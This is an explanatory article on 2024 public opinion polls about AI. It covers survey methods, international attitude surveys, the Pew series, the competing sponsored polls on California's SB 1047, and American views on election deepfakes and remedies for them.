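# Public opinion polls on AI risk and regulation in 2024

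## What did people feel about AI in 2024, and how was it measured?

In opinion polls on artificial intelligence (AI), pollsters ask people what they know about the technology, how they feel about it and which rules they want for it. These polls became much more common after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By 2024, legislators were drafting AI laws, about half the world's population lived in countries with elections that year, and many organisations wanted to find out what the public thought or to have poll results they could cite.

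University researchers and commercial polling firms ran the big international surveys, while research centres followed opinion within single countries over several years. Business lobbies also ran polls, as did advocacy groups such as the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), an American group that favours regulation. Lobbies and advocacy groups produced competing polls on SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety measures. A sponsor with a stake in the result can still run an honest poll, but it chooses which questions to ask and which answers to publish.

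### How a poll works

A pollster questions a sample, often about a thousand people, and uses their answers to estimate what the whole population would have said. How those people were chosen matters more than how many there are. The cheap method is to draw the sample from an opt-in online panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys. A probability panel is instead recruited by random selection, so that nearly everyone in the country had a known chance of being chosen. The research group Epoch AI (2026) used a probability panel for a survey of Americans in October 2026. That panel finds its members by sampling home addresses, and nobody can volunteer for it, which removes much of the self-selection. In one international poll, the polling company Ipsos (2025) used a probability panel in the United States and, elsewhere, online panels plus "river sampling", which recruits people as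 they browse the web. When a poll mixes methods like this, differences between countries may be partly due to the methods.

Few surveys of public opinion on AI use probability samples. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of surveys from 2014 to 2023, most of them academic. Of the 112 studies whose sampling could be classified, 18% used a probability sample, 39% used an online sample with some correction to make it resemble the population, and 43% used an uncorrected online sample.

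The usual correction is weighting, which means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. If graduates make up half of a sample but a third of the country, the pollster gives each graduate's answer a weight of two-thirds and each non-graduate's a weight of one and a third. This works only for traits the pollster has measured. People who enjoy filling in online surveys may also be more at ease with new technology than others of the same age and education, and weighting by those two traits would not remove the resulting bias from a poll about AI.

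The margin of error is how far chance in drawing the sample could move a poll's result, usually at 95% confidence. For a simple random sample of *n* people, it is at most 0.98 divided by the square root of *n*, or about 3 percentage points for 1,000 people and about 4.4 for 500. Halving it takes four times as many people. Strictly, the formula applies only to random samples, and opt-in panels are not random. Ipsos (2024) therefore reports a "credibility interval" for its online polls, a similar range based on a statistical model, of 3.5 points either way for 1,000 people and 5 points for 500. Neither range accounts for bias from question wording or from who agrees to answer.

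The way a question describes its subject and the arguments it includes can greatly change people's answers, which is called a question wording effect. Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose and which of those answers are reported. Dreksler and colleagues give a British example in which 43% of adults, the largest group, thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, while 28% thought the risks were greater and 14% thought the benefits were greater. Reporting only the last two figures would make opinion look two to one against AI.

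### The Toronto survey of 21 countries

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence (GPO-AI)* (2024) was one of the two large international surveys published in 2024. The institute, which studies technology and society at the University of Toronto, ran it with the university's Policy, Elections and Representation Lab. The report came out in May 2024, but the survey took place in October and November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, so its results don't reflect the events of 2024. The team collected 23,882 responses in 12 languages, with more than 1,000 from each of 21 countries, and used census figures to set targets so that each sample would resemble its country's population.

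The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New SRI/PEARL survey now published, reveals worldwide public opinion about AI*, a summary of the survey's main findings, reports that half of the respondents supported the development of AI. It also stresses that views differed widely between countries. Respondents in China, India, Indonesia and Kenya were the most positive, while those in France, the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom were the most negative.

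Some 73% of people felt they understood what AI is, but fewer had heard of particular uses of it. While 63% had heard of ChatGPT, only 30% had heard of deepfakes, which are images, video or audio made or altered by AI to show something that did not happen. Pollsters would soon ask Americans for their policy views on deepfakes, though most of this sample had not heard of them.

The survey team also gave respondents a list of eleven possible harms. Misuse for nefarious purposes and the effect on jobs came top, each named by 49%, followed by violations of privacy at 45%. Bias and discrimination, which experts often debate, was named by 24%. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), a yearly compilation of AI data by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives the figures by country. Being in favour of AI evidently does not rule out being worried about it,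 so a question about one is a poor guide to the other. Indonesia was among the countries most in favour of AI, yet it had the highest share worried about misuse, at 66%. In the United States, one of the countries least in favour, the share was 43%, below the average.

The findings on regulation look contradictory. Respondents preferred technology companies over any other candidate to regulate AI, but when asked directly, only 21% said they trusted these companies to regulate themselves.

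The two questions measure different things. When asked who should regulate AI, respondents compare several candidates. The Schwartz Reisman Institute describes them as divided, and when opinion is split, one candidate can come first with far less than half of the answers. The question about self-regulation covers a single arrangement with an obvious conflict of interest, since companies would write the rules that restrain them. A person could consistently think that only the companies understand the technology well enough to regulate it and that they shouldn't do so without oversight. Some respondents may also have been unsure, so 21% saying yes does not mean that 79% said no.

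Low regard for the alternatives probably helped the companies too. Dreksler and colleagues, whose review relies heavily on American and British surveys, found that trust in technology companies to govern themselves was low to middling, and that trust in governments was often not high either. This explanation has limits, because a later international survey found that 54% on average trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, with the United States lowest at 31%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The countries and the year differ from the Toronto survey's, so the 54% and the 21% are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. In a May 2024 poll, Project Liberty (2024), an American organisation that campaigns for people's control over their data online, asked how important it was for government to make rules and laws on AI. The share answering "very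 important" was 60% in the United Kingdom, 52% in the United States and 47% in France.

The Toronto result is therefore weak evidence that the public wanted companies in charge, but it has been cited for roughly that claim. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025), a study of how governments consult citizens about AI, reports that people prefer that the companies developing AI regulate it. It includes the 21% figure but omits that respondents were divided.

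### The Ipsos monitor of 32 countries

The other large survey, the Ipsos AI Monitor 2024, had more recent data. Ipsos questioned 23,685 adults under 75 in 32 countries between 19 April and 3 May 2024. Respondents answered online, except in India, where interviewers questioned about 1,800 of the 2,200 respondents face to face.

Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements. On average, 53% agreed that products and services using AI made them excited (54% in 2023), and 50% agreed that such products made them nervous (52% in 2023). Some people must have agreed with both statements, since the shares add up to more than 100%. Sixty per cent expected AI to change how they did their job within five years and 36% expected it to replace that job, yet among people with a job, 37% thought AI would make it better and only 16% thought AI would make it worse.

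Feelings about AI varied widely by country. Excitement reached 80% in China, 76% in Indonesia and Thailand, and 73% in South Korea. In the six mainly English-speaking countries (the United States, Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Ireland and New Zealand), excitement ranged from 34% to 43%, and nervousness, at 63% to 67%, was higher than in any other country surveyed. Japan fit neither group, with 47% excited and 25% nervous. The Japanese were also the least likely to say they had a good understanding of AI.

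Part of the contrast probably comes from the samples. Ipsos regards its samples in 18 countries as representative of adults under 75. In 13 others, including China, Indonesia, Thailand, Mexico and Brazil, respondents were more urban, better educated or richer than the population, and Ipsos advises reading the results as the views of the more "connected" part of society. The Indian sample is also urban. Of the 13 most excited countries, 12 have samples of this kind. Better-educated people tend to be more hopeful about AI, as Stanford HAI noted of the 2023 wave, so the figures for these countries are probably too high. But the samples are unlikely to explain the whole contrast, since 73% of respondents were excited in South Korea, where Ipsos considers the sample representative, compared with only 40% in Ireland, where the sample is "connected".

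The "global" average covers 32 countries and gives each equal weight, so Ireland counts for as much as China. Ipsos does not claim that the average represents the world's population.

### Did excitement cool?

Between 2022 and 2023, the average share of people whom AI made nervous rose from 39% to 52%, with increases in every country polled in both years. The small changes in 2024 looked like a pause by comparison. In "A peak or plateau?", Ipsos suggested that worry might have peaked because people were getting used to AI, or that it might have only reached a plateau and would rise again as AI tools spread through schools, workplaces and entertainment.

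The published averages are weak evidence for either interpretation because the list of countries changed. Romania was in the 2023 survey but not the 2024 one, while China and Switzerland have figures only for 2024. China affects the comparison most because respondents there were far more excited and far less nervous than average. Averaging only the 30 countries with figures for both years avoids this problem.

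| % agreeing that AI products make them… | Excited, 2023 | Excited, 2024 | Nervous, 2023 | Nervous, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 80 | 76 | 57 | 52 |
| Indonesia | 75 | 76 | 48 | 48 |
| Brazil | 66 | 56 | 51 | 47 |
| Japan | 51 | 47 | 23 | 25 |
| Argentina | 46 | 52 | 46 | 47 |
| Great Britain | 42 | 38 | 65 | 64 |
| United States | 36 | 34 | 63 | 64 |
| Average of the 30 countries | 53.7 | 52.1 | 51.9 | 51.0 |

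On this basis, excitement fell by 1.6 points and nervousness by 0.9. Adding China had made the fall in excitement look smaller and the fall in nervousness look larger.

Between 2023 and 2024, excitement fell in 19 countries, rose in nine and stayed level in two, but only Brazil's ten-point drop is clearly too large to attribute to chance. The margin of error for a change between two independent polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. If the 2023 samples were about as large as those of 2024, chance becomes an unlikely explanation for changes of about 5 points or more in a country with 1,000 respondents, and about 7 or more in a country with 500. Spain's five-point drop is borderline, and Argentina's six-point rise, from a sample of 500, could be due to chance.

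Errors in individual countries partly cancel out in an average, so the range for all 30 together is narrower, at about 1.1 points either way. The fall in excitement is slightly larger than that, so excitement probably did decline a little. The fall in nervousness is within the range and may not reflect a real change.

Excitement also seems to have fallen where it was high and stayed roughly level elsewhere. In the 17 countries where at least half of respondents were excited in 2023, it fell by 3.4 points on average, while in the other 13 it rose by 0.7. Sorting countries by an imperfect measurement produces a little convergence by chance, but with countries spread from 32% to 80%, chance would account for only a fraction of a point.

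Although excitement fell, opinion of AI products did not worsen. Ipsos also asked whether they had more benefits than drawbacks, and agreement across the same 30 countries was essentially unchanged, moving from 54.1% to 54.6%. The change since 2022 was more positive. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) described the world as growing "cautiously optimistic" because the share of people with a favourable view rose between 2022 and 2024 in 18 of the 26 countries polled in both years. Ipsos and Google's *Our Life with AI* (2025) was more positive still and claimed that appetite for responsibly developed AI had grown and concern had fallen. However, it was a separate survey sponsored by Google, which sells AI products.

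### The American series, and what came after

A better measure for the United States comes from the Pew Research Center (2026), a non-partisan research organisation in Washington. Since 2021 it has repeatedly asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Dreksler and colleagues knew of no long-running American tracker of attitudes to AI, and this single question is the nearest thing to one. Pew asks it of a probability panel and, until mid-2024, lent tablets to members who had no internet at home.

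| Survey | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

The 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they do, so that row is not strictly comparable with the rest. The share of people who were mainly concerned jumped between December 2022 and August 2023, the first months of ChatGPT. Most of the increase came from people who would earlier have called themselves equally concerned and excited. The share has since stayed between 50% and 52%. The margin of error in 2026 was 1.8 points, so these small movements are not evidence of a trend. The Ipsos series also rose sharply by mid-2023 and then changed little. The two series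 used very different methods, so their agreement is a good reason to believe the pattern.

Polls seem to differ on how many Americans were excited about AI in 2024. In spring, 34% told Ipsos that AI products made them excited. In August, 11% told the Pew Research Center that they were more excited than concerned. Ipsos let people say they were both excited and nervous, while Pew asked which feeling was stronger and offered a middle answer, which 38% chose. Many of those 38% would presumably have agreed that AI excited them if Pew had asked that, and nothing suggests that excitement actually fell by two-thirds over the summer.

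Later international survey waves slightly support the "plateau" reading. Stanford HAI reports that nervousness was back at 52% in March and April 2025, although the share of people seeing more benefits than drawbacks had also risen, from 55% to 59%. The list of countries had changed again, so both changes need the same caution as those of 2024. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), almost as many people were excited as were nervous, and many were both.

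Opinion can shift within some groups or on some questions even when overall totals are steady. The Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) reports that worry among young American adults was still rising in 2026 and their excitement had dropped. The share of Americans who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years also rose, from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

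## Did Californians support SB 1047?

In early 2024, Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill about the most expensive AI models. In California, outside groups that help draft and promote a bill can be its co-sponsors. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a supporter's account of the campaign, lists three: the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice and the progressive non-profit Economic Security Project Action.

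SB 1047 covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power, according to Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024). It also covered modified versions if the modification cost more than $10 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", publish a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and keep the ability to shut down models under their control. Such harms included mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage or something comparable, according to the podcast discussion *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). The state attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (*SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024).

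### Who ran the polls

Two of the bill's co-sponsors paid for polls on it. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), and Economic Security Project Action commissioned YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a national poll. AIPI ran three polls alone, beginning with its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) in July, and a fourth with Dean Ball, who opposed the bill.

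On the other side, the California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, hired the polling firm Bold Decision. Rosenblatt, a partner at the firm, reported the results in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). The only pollsters without an evident stake were academics at the University of Southern California (USC) and two campuses of California State University, who published their results in USC's *State poll* (2024).

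AIPI's late-August figure comes from a 28 August article by the journalist Garrison Lovely in The American Prospect, which gave no details of the sample. The last column of the table excludes people who were neutral or unsure.

| Dates in 2024 | Pollster and sponsor | Sample | Margin of error (points) | Support (%) | Oppose (%) | Support among those taking a side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
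| 18–22 May | David Binder Research for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 800 likely voters | 3.5 | 77 | – | – |
| 9 July | AIPI | 1,000 voters | 5.2 | 59 | 20 | 75 |
| 4–5 August | AIPI | 1,000 voters | 4.9 | 65 | 25 | 72 |
| 9–12 August | Bold Decision for the California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely voters | 3.1 | 28 | 46 | 38 |
| Late August | AIPI | – | – | 70 | – | – |
| 11–13 September | YouGov for Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered voters, nationwide | 3.1 | 78 | 12 | 87 |
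| 13–14 September | AIPI with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely voters | 3.5 | 62 | 25 | 71 |
| 12–25 September | USC and California State University | 1,685 likely voters | 2.4 | 56.9 | 14.7 | 79 |

The Chamber's poll is the outlier. Its pollster, Bold Decision, found 28% support in interviews that began four days after AIPI finished a poll showing 65%. Chance could account for a gap of about 6 points between two such polls, but not 37, and nothing suggests that Californians turned against the bill that week. The gap is mostly due to differences in the questions the two polls asked.

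### How the pollsters described the bill

David Binder Research asked about a proposal to make companies test the "next generation of most powerful AI systems" before releasing them. If testing showed that a system could cause catastrophic harm, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards", and the attorney general could hold it accountable if it failed to. This is a roughly accurate summary of the bill's core, but respondents also read three examples of catastrophe (disrupting the financial system, shutting down the power grid and creating biological weapons) and no costs or objections. Support was 77% overall and 73% among Republicans. Overall support rose to 82% when respondents received more information about the bill's provisions, as one would expect if that information was also favourable.

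YouGov's respondents read almost the same description of the bill as those in the Californian poll, plus a remark that it could have national effects. In *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), Economic Security Project Action said that the national results were similar to the Californian ones. Since the questions were nearly identical, this is unsurprising, and it doesn't show how people would have answered a different question. The headline's 80% came from a follow-up question on whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, with no "not sure" option. When respondents could say they were unsure, 10% did, and support was 78%.

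Bold Decision described the bill very differently. It told respondents that SB 1047 would create a new state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", and that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". It added that some say such regulations could drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. The question contained no argument for the bill and did not mention safety, testing or catastrophic harm, so respondents who knew nothing about SB 1047 could not have worked out its purpose.

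The preceding question in Rosenblatt's memo probably biased the answers further. Respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, then rated how important it was for the state to lead the industry. So they had just been thinking about what California could gain from AI when they read that a bill might drive it away.

Bold Decision's wording also opened with the new state office to oversee developers. That office had 53% support in July, the lowest of the eight elements of the bill that AIPI asked about separately. Safety measures for advanced models had 74%, and liability for catastrophic harm had 70%.

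AIPI's July question included arguments from both sides. It described a law that would require companies "that develop advanced AI" to conduct safety tests, and make them liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. The arguments for the law mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons. The arguments against it were that it would harm innovation, push companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest.

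None of these questions mentioned the $100 million threshold, which was the most useful fact for judging whom the bill would affect.

### The dispute over the Chamber's question

The Chamber publicised its result through a Politico newsletter before it published the full wording. When Lovely obtained the question, Wiener called it a "manipulative push poll question" about "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A push poll is strictly campaigning disguised as a poll, but Wiener's complaint was that the question argued for one answer. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security Project Action's California branch, noted that even with such leading questions the Chamber could not find a majority against the bill. Wiener and Olle both supported the bill, but a Democratic strategist with no connection to it also called the question "really badly biased".

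The Chamber replied that the question came directly from language in the bill, and pointed to the text on financial penalties. It had some basis for mentioning an agency and fines. The bill contained penalties, and the draft at the time included a new state office, although Kohler describes the office's tasks as issuing guidance, receiving developers' certifications and promoting oversight. Later amendments replaced the office with a nine-member board.

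It had much less basis for "small startup companies". According to Lovely, the $100 million threshold was higher than the estimated training cost of any model known at the time. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the range of developers covered among the points opponents had misrepresented. Some startups could have come under the bill, since Kohler calls Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, a startup, but a company that can spend $100 million on training one model is not small.

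Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, made a better argument about small developers, warning that they would be reluctant to build on open models that might have to be shut down. Bold Decision could fairly have included this objection in its poll, but its respondents read about fines, not this indirect harm.

A campaign can legitimately use one-sided questions to learn how voters react to its best arguments, and Rosenblatt does say that voters answered after they were "presented information" about the bill. But he also writes that voters "express great concern" about the effect of such laws on jobs and innovation, and none of the five questions in his memo asked about that concern. Respondents had read about lost jobs in the question on the bill, and Rosenblatt then treated their opposition as evidence that they were worried about jobs.

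The Binder question was also one-sided, and its 77% measures how voters react to the sponsors' case. I would still trust it more than the Chamber's 28%, because it described the bill's main requirement correctly, even though it left out objections.

### Were AIPI's own questions fair?

Lovely reports in *Californians Want Controls on AI* (2024), a Guardian opinion article criticising the veto, that opponents of the bill dismissed the favourable polls as biased because sympathetic groups had run them. AIPI states in *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, its release on the July poll, that part of its mission is to "pressure lawmakers to take action".

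Critics could object to the July wording. It described concrete dangers in the supporters' case, while the opponents' case combined arguments with an accusation that supporters were "fear mongering". A respondent who dislikes name-calling might have sided with supporters for that reason alone. The question also left out the serious objections that the science of AI safety was too immature to write into law and that regulation should be left to the federal government. Even so, the strategist who criticised the Chamber's question thought AIPI's was much fairer because it at least attempted balance.

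Many of AIPI's respondents had no firm view. In July, 59% supported the bill, but only 47% of the same people wanted their state legislators to vote for it, and 52% wanted Newsom to sign it. Opposition was also lower on those two questions, at 15% and 14%, as more people said they were unsure. On the vote in the legislature, 38% were unsure, compared with 22% on the bill itself.

The release also highlighted the 64% support among tech workers. AIPI did not state how many there were, but its breakdown of the answers implies that they made up only about a tenth of the sample, or roughly 100 people. With a group that small, chance alone could move the figure by 9 points or more.

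Lovely wrote that support in the statewide polls rose over time, and it did rise in AIPI's own three polls, from 59% to 65% to 70%. The first rise, of 6 points, may be due to chance. The first two polls had margins of error of 5.2 and 4.9 points, so the margin on the difference between them is about 7.1 points (the square root of 5.2² + 4.9²). Opposition also rose, from 20% to 25%, as fewer people were unsure, so the bill's lead barely changed, from 39 points to 40. The 11-point rise in support between July and late August is too large to be explained by chance if the last sample was about as big as the others. But without the last poll's figure for opposition, it is impossible to tell whether the bill's lead grew or undecided people again moved to both sides.

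### The poll that both sides wrote

In September, AIPI's executive director, Daniel Colson, wrote a questionnaire with Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. AIPI published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* and presented the project as an answer to criticism of earlier polls. Astral Codex Ten calls it an "adversarial collaboration", a study that people who disagree design together so that neither side can later blame the method.

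The opening question described the bill in more detail than AIPI had in July, including the audits, the new state board and the attorney general's power to sue. Opponents' arguments came first this time and were stronger. Respondents read that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which opponents considered essential for competition, innovation and safety research. Supporters' arguments again concerned cyberattacks and biological weapons. Respondents favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, with majority support among Democrats, independents and Republicans.

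AIPI then asked the same people which side's arguments they agreed with more. The opponents' case now included the claims that AI laws should focus on current harms and that long-term risks were a national matter. The bill's supporters still led, 54% to 28%. Finally, AIPI told respondents who was on each side and strengthened the opponents' argument about the burden on small companies. The supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and a large trade union. The opponents included the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed and many startups and investors. The supporters' lead shrank to 15 points, 48% to 33%, with 19% unsure.

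The supporters' lead fell from 37 points to 15 over three questions. Democrats account for much of the change. Support went from 68% to 61% to 50% among Democrats, and from 53% to 46% to 47% among Republicans. Pelosi and Breed are Democrats, and Musk had become popular with Republicans, so many respondents may have taken cues from public figures they trusted when the poll named them.

The three figures don't measure how many people changed their minds, because supporting a bill is different from agreeing more with its supporters, and no comparison group saw the names without the extra arguments. Still, the switch from "support" to "agree" probably did not cause the drop by itself, and the new arguments and names are a more likely cause. In AIPI's July poll, 59% supported the bill and 57% agreed more with its supporters. In early August, when AIPI also asked about changes that Anthropic wanted,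 the figures were 65% and 70%.

The joint poll is the best evidence of how the bill would have fared in a real debate, and it suggests that support was broad but fairly soft. Opposition stayed well below the Chamber's 46%, even after respondents read objections that an opponent of the bill had helped write.

Ball did not discuss the poll in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional the day after the veto. He thought Newsom was right to veto the bill because it tried to do too much at once, and he pointed out that major provisions, such as identity checks on data centre customers, had received hardly any public debate. This is also a reason for caution about the polls, since few respondents can have had a view on those provisions before a pollster described them. Ball did not claim that the public agreed with him, and wrote that, given public sentiment about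 AI, a broad anti-AI movement might be "the path of least resistance" for the bill's supporters.

### What the university poll adds

The academics' poll matters because a sponsor's interest in the bill can't explain its result. It also had the largest sample. Of its respondents, 56.9% supported the bill, 14.7% opposed it and 28.4% took neither side. Christian Grose, a political scientist at USC who worked on the poll, called the bill "quite popular".

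USC describes SB 1047 as a bill to make developers of advanced models adopt safety measures, but does not say whether respondents read any objections to it. If they read only a short description like this, low opposition is to be expected, as in the YouGov poll. The result therefore does not show how people would have weighed the bill's downsides. However, it makes it hard to argue that the bill's supporters manufactured the majorities in the other polls.

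The university poll differed from the joint poll of the same month mainly in that more respondents had no opinion. Support and opposition were both lower, but among people who took a side, 79% favoured the bill, compared with 71% in the joint poll.

### California or Washington?

The polls also seem to differ on who should regulate AI. When Bold Decision asked whether policies for safe and responsible AI were best addressed at the federal or state level, 51% chose federal and 25% chose state. In the joint poll, 47% said California should take the lead if Congress did not act, and 34% said only the federal government should handle the matter, to avoid a confusing patchwork of state laws.

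Bold Decision's respondents had just read the hostile description of a state law, which may have put some of them off. The two questions also differ, since one is about the ideal arrangement and the other is about what to do if it doesn't happen. Someone can prefer a federal law and still want California to act while there isn't one. Wiener held roughly that position. Kohler reports that he would have welcomed strong federal legislation to replace SB 1047, so he could have given the "federal" answer to the Chamber's pollster and the "California" answer to AIPI's.

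Ball preferred federal action because the bill would have applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. Neither question mentioned this reach, which led him to call the bill "approximately federal" in the discussion with Rozenshtein and colleagues. Californians might see that reach as an advantage, but voters elsewhere would have had no say in electing the legislators who wrote the rules.

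In AIPI's July poll, 57% wanted California to lead on regulation, while 16% chose the alternative, which was to avoid "overly harsh regulations". The question did not offer federal regulation as an option, so the 57% is not comparable with the Chamber's 51%. None of these polls let respondents choose both state and federal regulation, and those who preferred federal rules did not necessarily want to stop states from making their own. In May 2025, after the House of Representatives had voted for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reported that Americans across the political spectrum strongly opposed the ban. The report came from Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that also opposed it.

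## What did Americans want done about election deepfakes and open-source AI?

National pollsters also asked about deepfakes in the presidential election, a more immediate problem than the possible catastrophes SB 1047 addressed, and about whether companies should be free to publish powerful AI models for anyone to download. Very different kinds of pollsters got similar results on deepfakes. Most of the evidence on open models comes from AIPI, and the answers are harder to interpret.

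### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, people in the state began receiving a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote for the November election", implying that if they voted in the primary, they couldn't vote in November. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a penalty decision by the American telecoms regulator, the political consultant Steve Kramer wrote the script. An acquaintance made the recording for $150 with software from ElevenLabs. A calling firm placed 9,581 calls that day, and the caller ID showed the number of a prominent local Democrat who had no part in the scheme.

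The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID, not for the fake voice. He admitted arranging the calls and said he meant them as a warning about AI. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

AIPI polled 1,103 voters on 12 February 2024, four days after the FCC ruled that existing restrictions on recorded calls also covered AI-generated voices. The poll found that 81% approved of the ruling and 75% thought using deepfakes to try to influence elections should be illegal. Most also wanted to hold the makers of the software responsible, although support fell as the questions became more specific. While 84% said companies should be liable if people used their models to make fake political content, 70% supported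 legislation to that effect and 66% would hold ElevenLabs liable for the New Hampshire call. The margin of error was 4.6 points, so chance does not explain the drop from 84% to 66%. AIPI opened its release by claiming that more than 80% would hold ElevenLabs liable, but its own list of results gives the figure as 66%.

### What people expected from the campaign

Elon University in North Carolina polled 1,020 adults from a probability panel between 19 and 21 April. *AI & Politics '24* (Rainie and Husser, 2024) reports that 78% thought at least one of three abuses of AI was "very" or "somewhat" likely to affect the outcome of the presidential election. The three abuses were manipulation of social media (73% thought this likely to affect the outcome), fake information, video and audio (70%), and attempts to persuade some voters to stay at home (62%).

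The same people gave less definite answers when Elon asked whether AI would help or hurt the election process, without listing any abuses: 39% said it would hurt, 5% said it would help, 17% expected little impact and 37% were not sure. Anyone who thinks AI abuses will affect who becomes president would presumably also think AI is bad for the election, so many of the 78% who expected such an effect were probably reacting to the examples rather than expressing a settled view.

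About seven in ten respondents were not confident that most voters could detect faked photos, video or audio. Fewer doubted their own ability: 45% for photos, 47% for video and 52% for audio. Both can be true, since only 42% were confident about photos, and most voters could be unable to spot a fake even if all of that group could. But those who were confident probably overestimated their ability. In tests, people correctly tell real from AI-generated media about 50% to 60% of the time, barely better than guessing, according to Bernard (2024) in *Poll Indicates Broad Support for Regulating AI-Generated Media Related to Elections*.

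Pew Research Center's *Americans in both parties are concerned over the impact of AI* (2024) reports a survey from closer to the election, conducted between 26 August and 2 September. In it, 39% of Americans expected people to use AI mostly for bad purposes in the campaign, 5% mostly for good and 27% equally for both. A majority (57%) were extremely or very concerned that people trying to influence the election would use AI to spread fake or misleading information. This concern was about as common among Republicans (56%) as Democrats (58%), but more common among people aged 65 and over (68%) than those under 30 (48%).

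The headline figure depends heavily on how a pollster groups the answers. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 153 September 2024 Final Topline* (2024) reports that another 25% were "somewhat" concerned, so the same question could have produced a headline of 82%. In early February, the progressive pollster Data for Progress had found a similar share, 80%, "very" or "somewhat" concerned about deepfakes of candidates.

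### Which remedies they favoured

Labeling was the mildest remedy that pollsters proposed. Fairclough and Blank's *Voters Overwhelmingly Believe in Regulating Deepfakes and the Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 83% of likely voters wanted to require AI companies to label AI-generated content used to influence elections. Data for Progress ran this poll with Accountable Tech, a group that campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies. Respondents first read a short description of deepfakes, which was sensible because fewer than a third of people in the Toronto survey had heard of them.

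The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tested whether voters would still support AI regulations after hearing objections. It briefed 3,610 registered voters on AI, then gave them arguments for and against each proposal. Experts on both sides had reviewed the arguments. *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that 84% favoured banning deepfakes in campaign advertisements, including 83% of Republicans and 86% of Democrats, and that 83% favoured labels on all publicly shared deepfakes. Majorities also found many of the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that bans violate freedom of expression. The sample came from an opt-in online panel, but the result is still the best evidence that support for these rules did not depend on hearing only one side.

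In August, YouGov polled 1,118 voters for Tech Policy Press, a publication about technology and democracy, on measures from two bills in Congress. Bernard reports that the most popular measure was disclosure of AI in political advertisements. AIPI's *New Poll*, from June, had found less support for a similar rule that put the duty on broadcasters, with 73% of Democrats in favour but only 53% of Republicans. Some people may have objected to making broadcasters responsible for an advertiser's choices.

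| Dates in 2024 | Poll | Remedy | Support (%) | Oppose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January–5 February | Data for Progress and Accountable Tech | AI companies must label content that people use to influence elections | 83 | – |
| 12 February | AIPI | AI companies are liable if people use their models for political deepfakes | 70 | 13 |
| 16–23 February | University of Maryland | Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84 | – |
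| 16–23 February | University of Maryland | Labels on all publicly shared deepfakes | 83 | – |
| 1–5 June | AIPI | Broadcasters must disclose AI in political advertisements | 64 | – |
| 26–28 August | YouGov for Tech Policy Press | Disclosure of AI in political advertisements | 87 | 5 |
| 26–28 August | YouGov for Tech Policy Press | Ban on deceptive AI content about federal candidates on social media | 78 | 10 |
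| 26–28 August | YouGov for Tech Policy Press | Candidates may sue to have deceptive AI content about them taken down | 77 | 8 |

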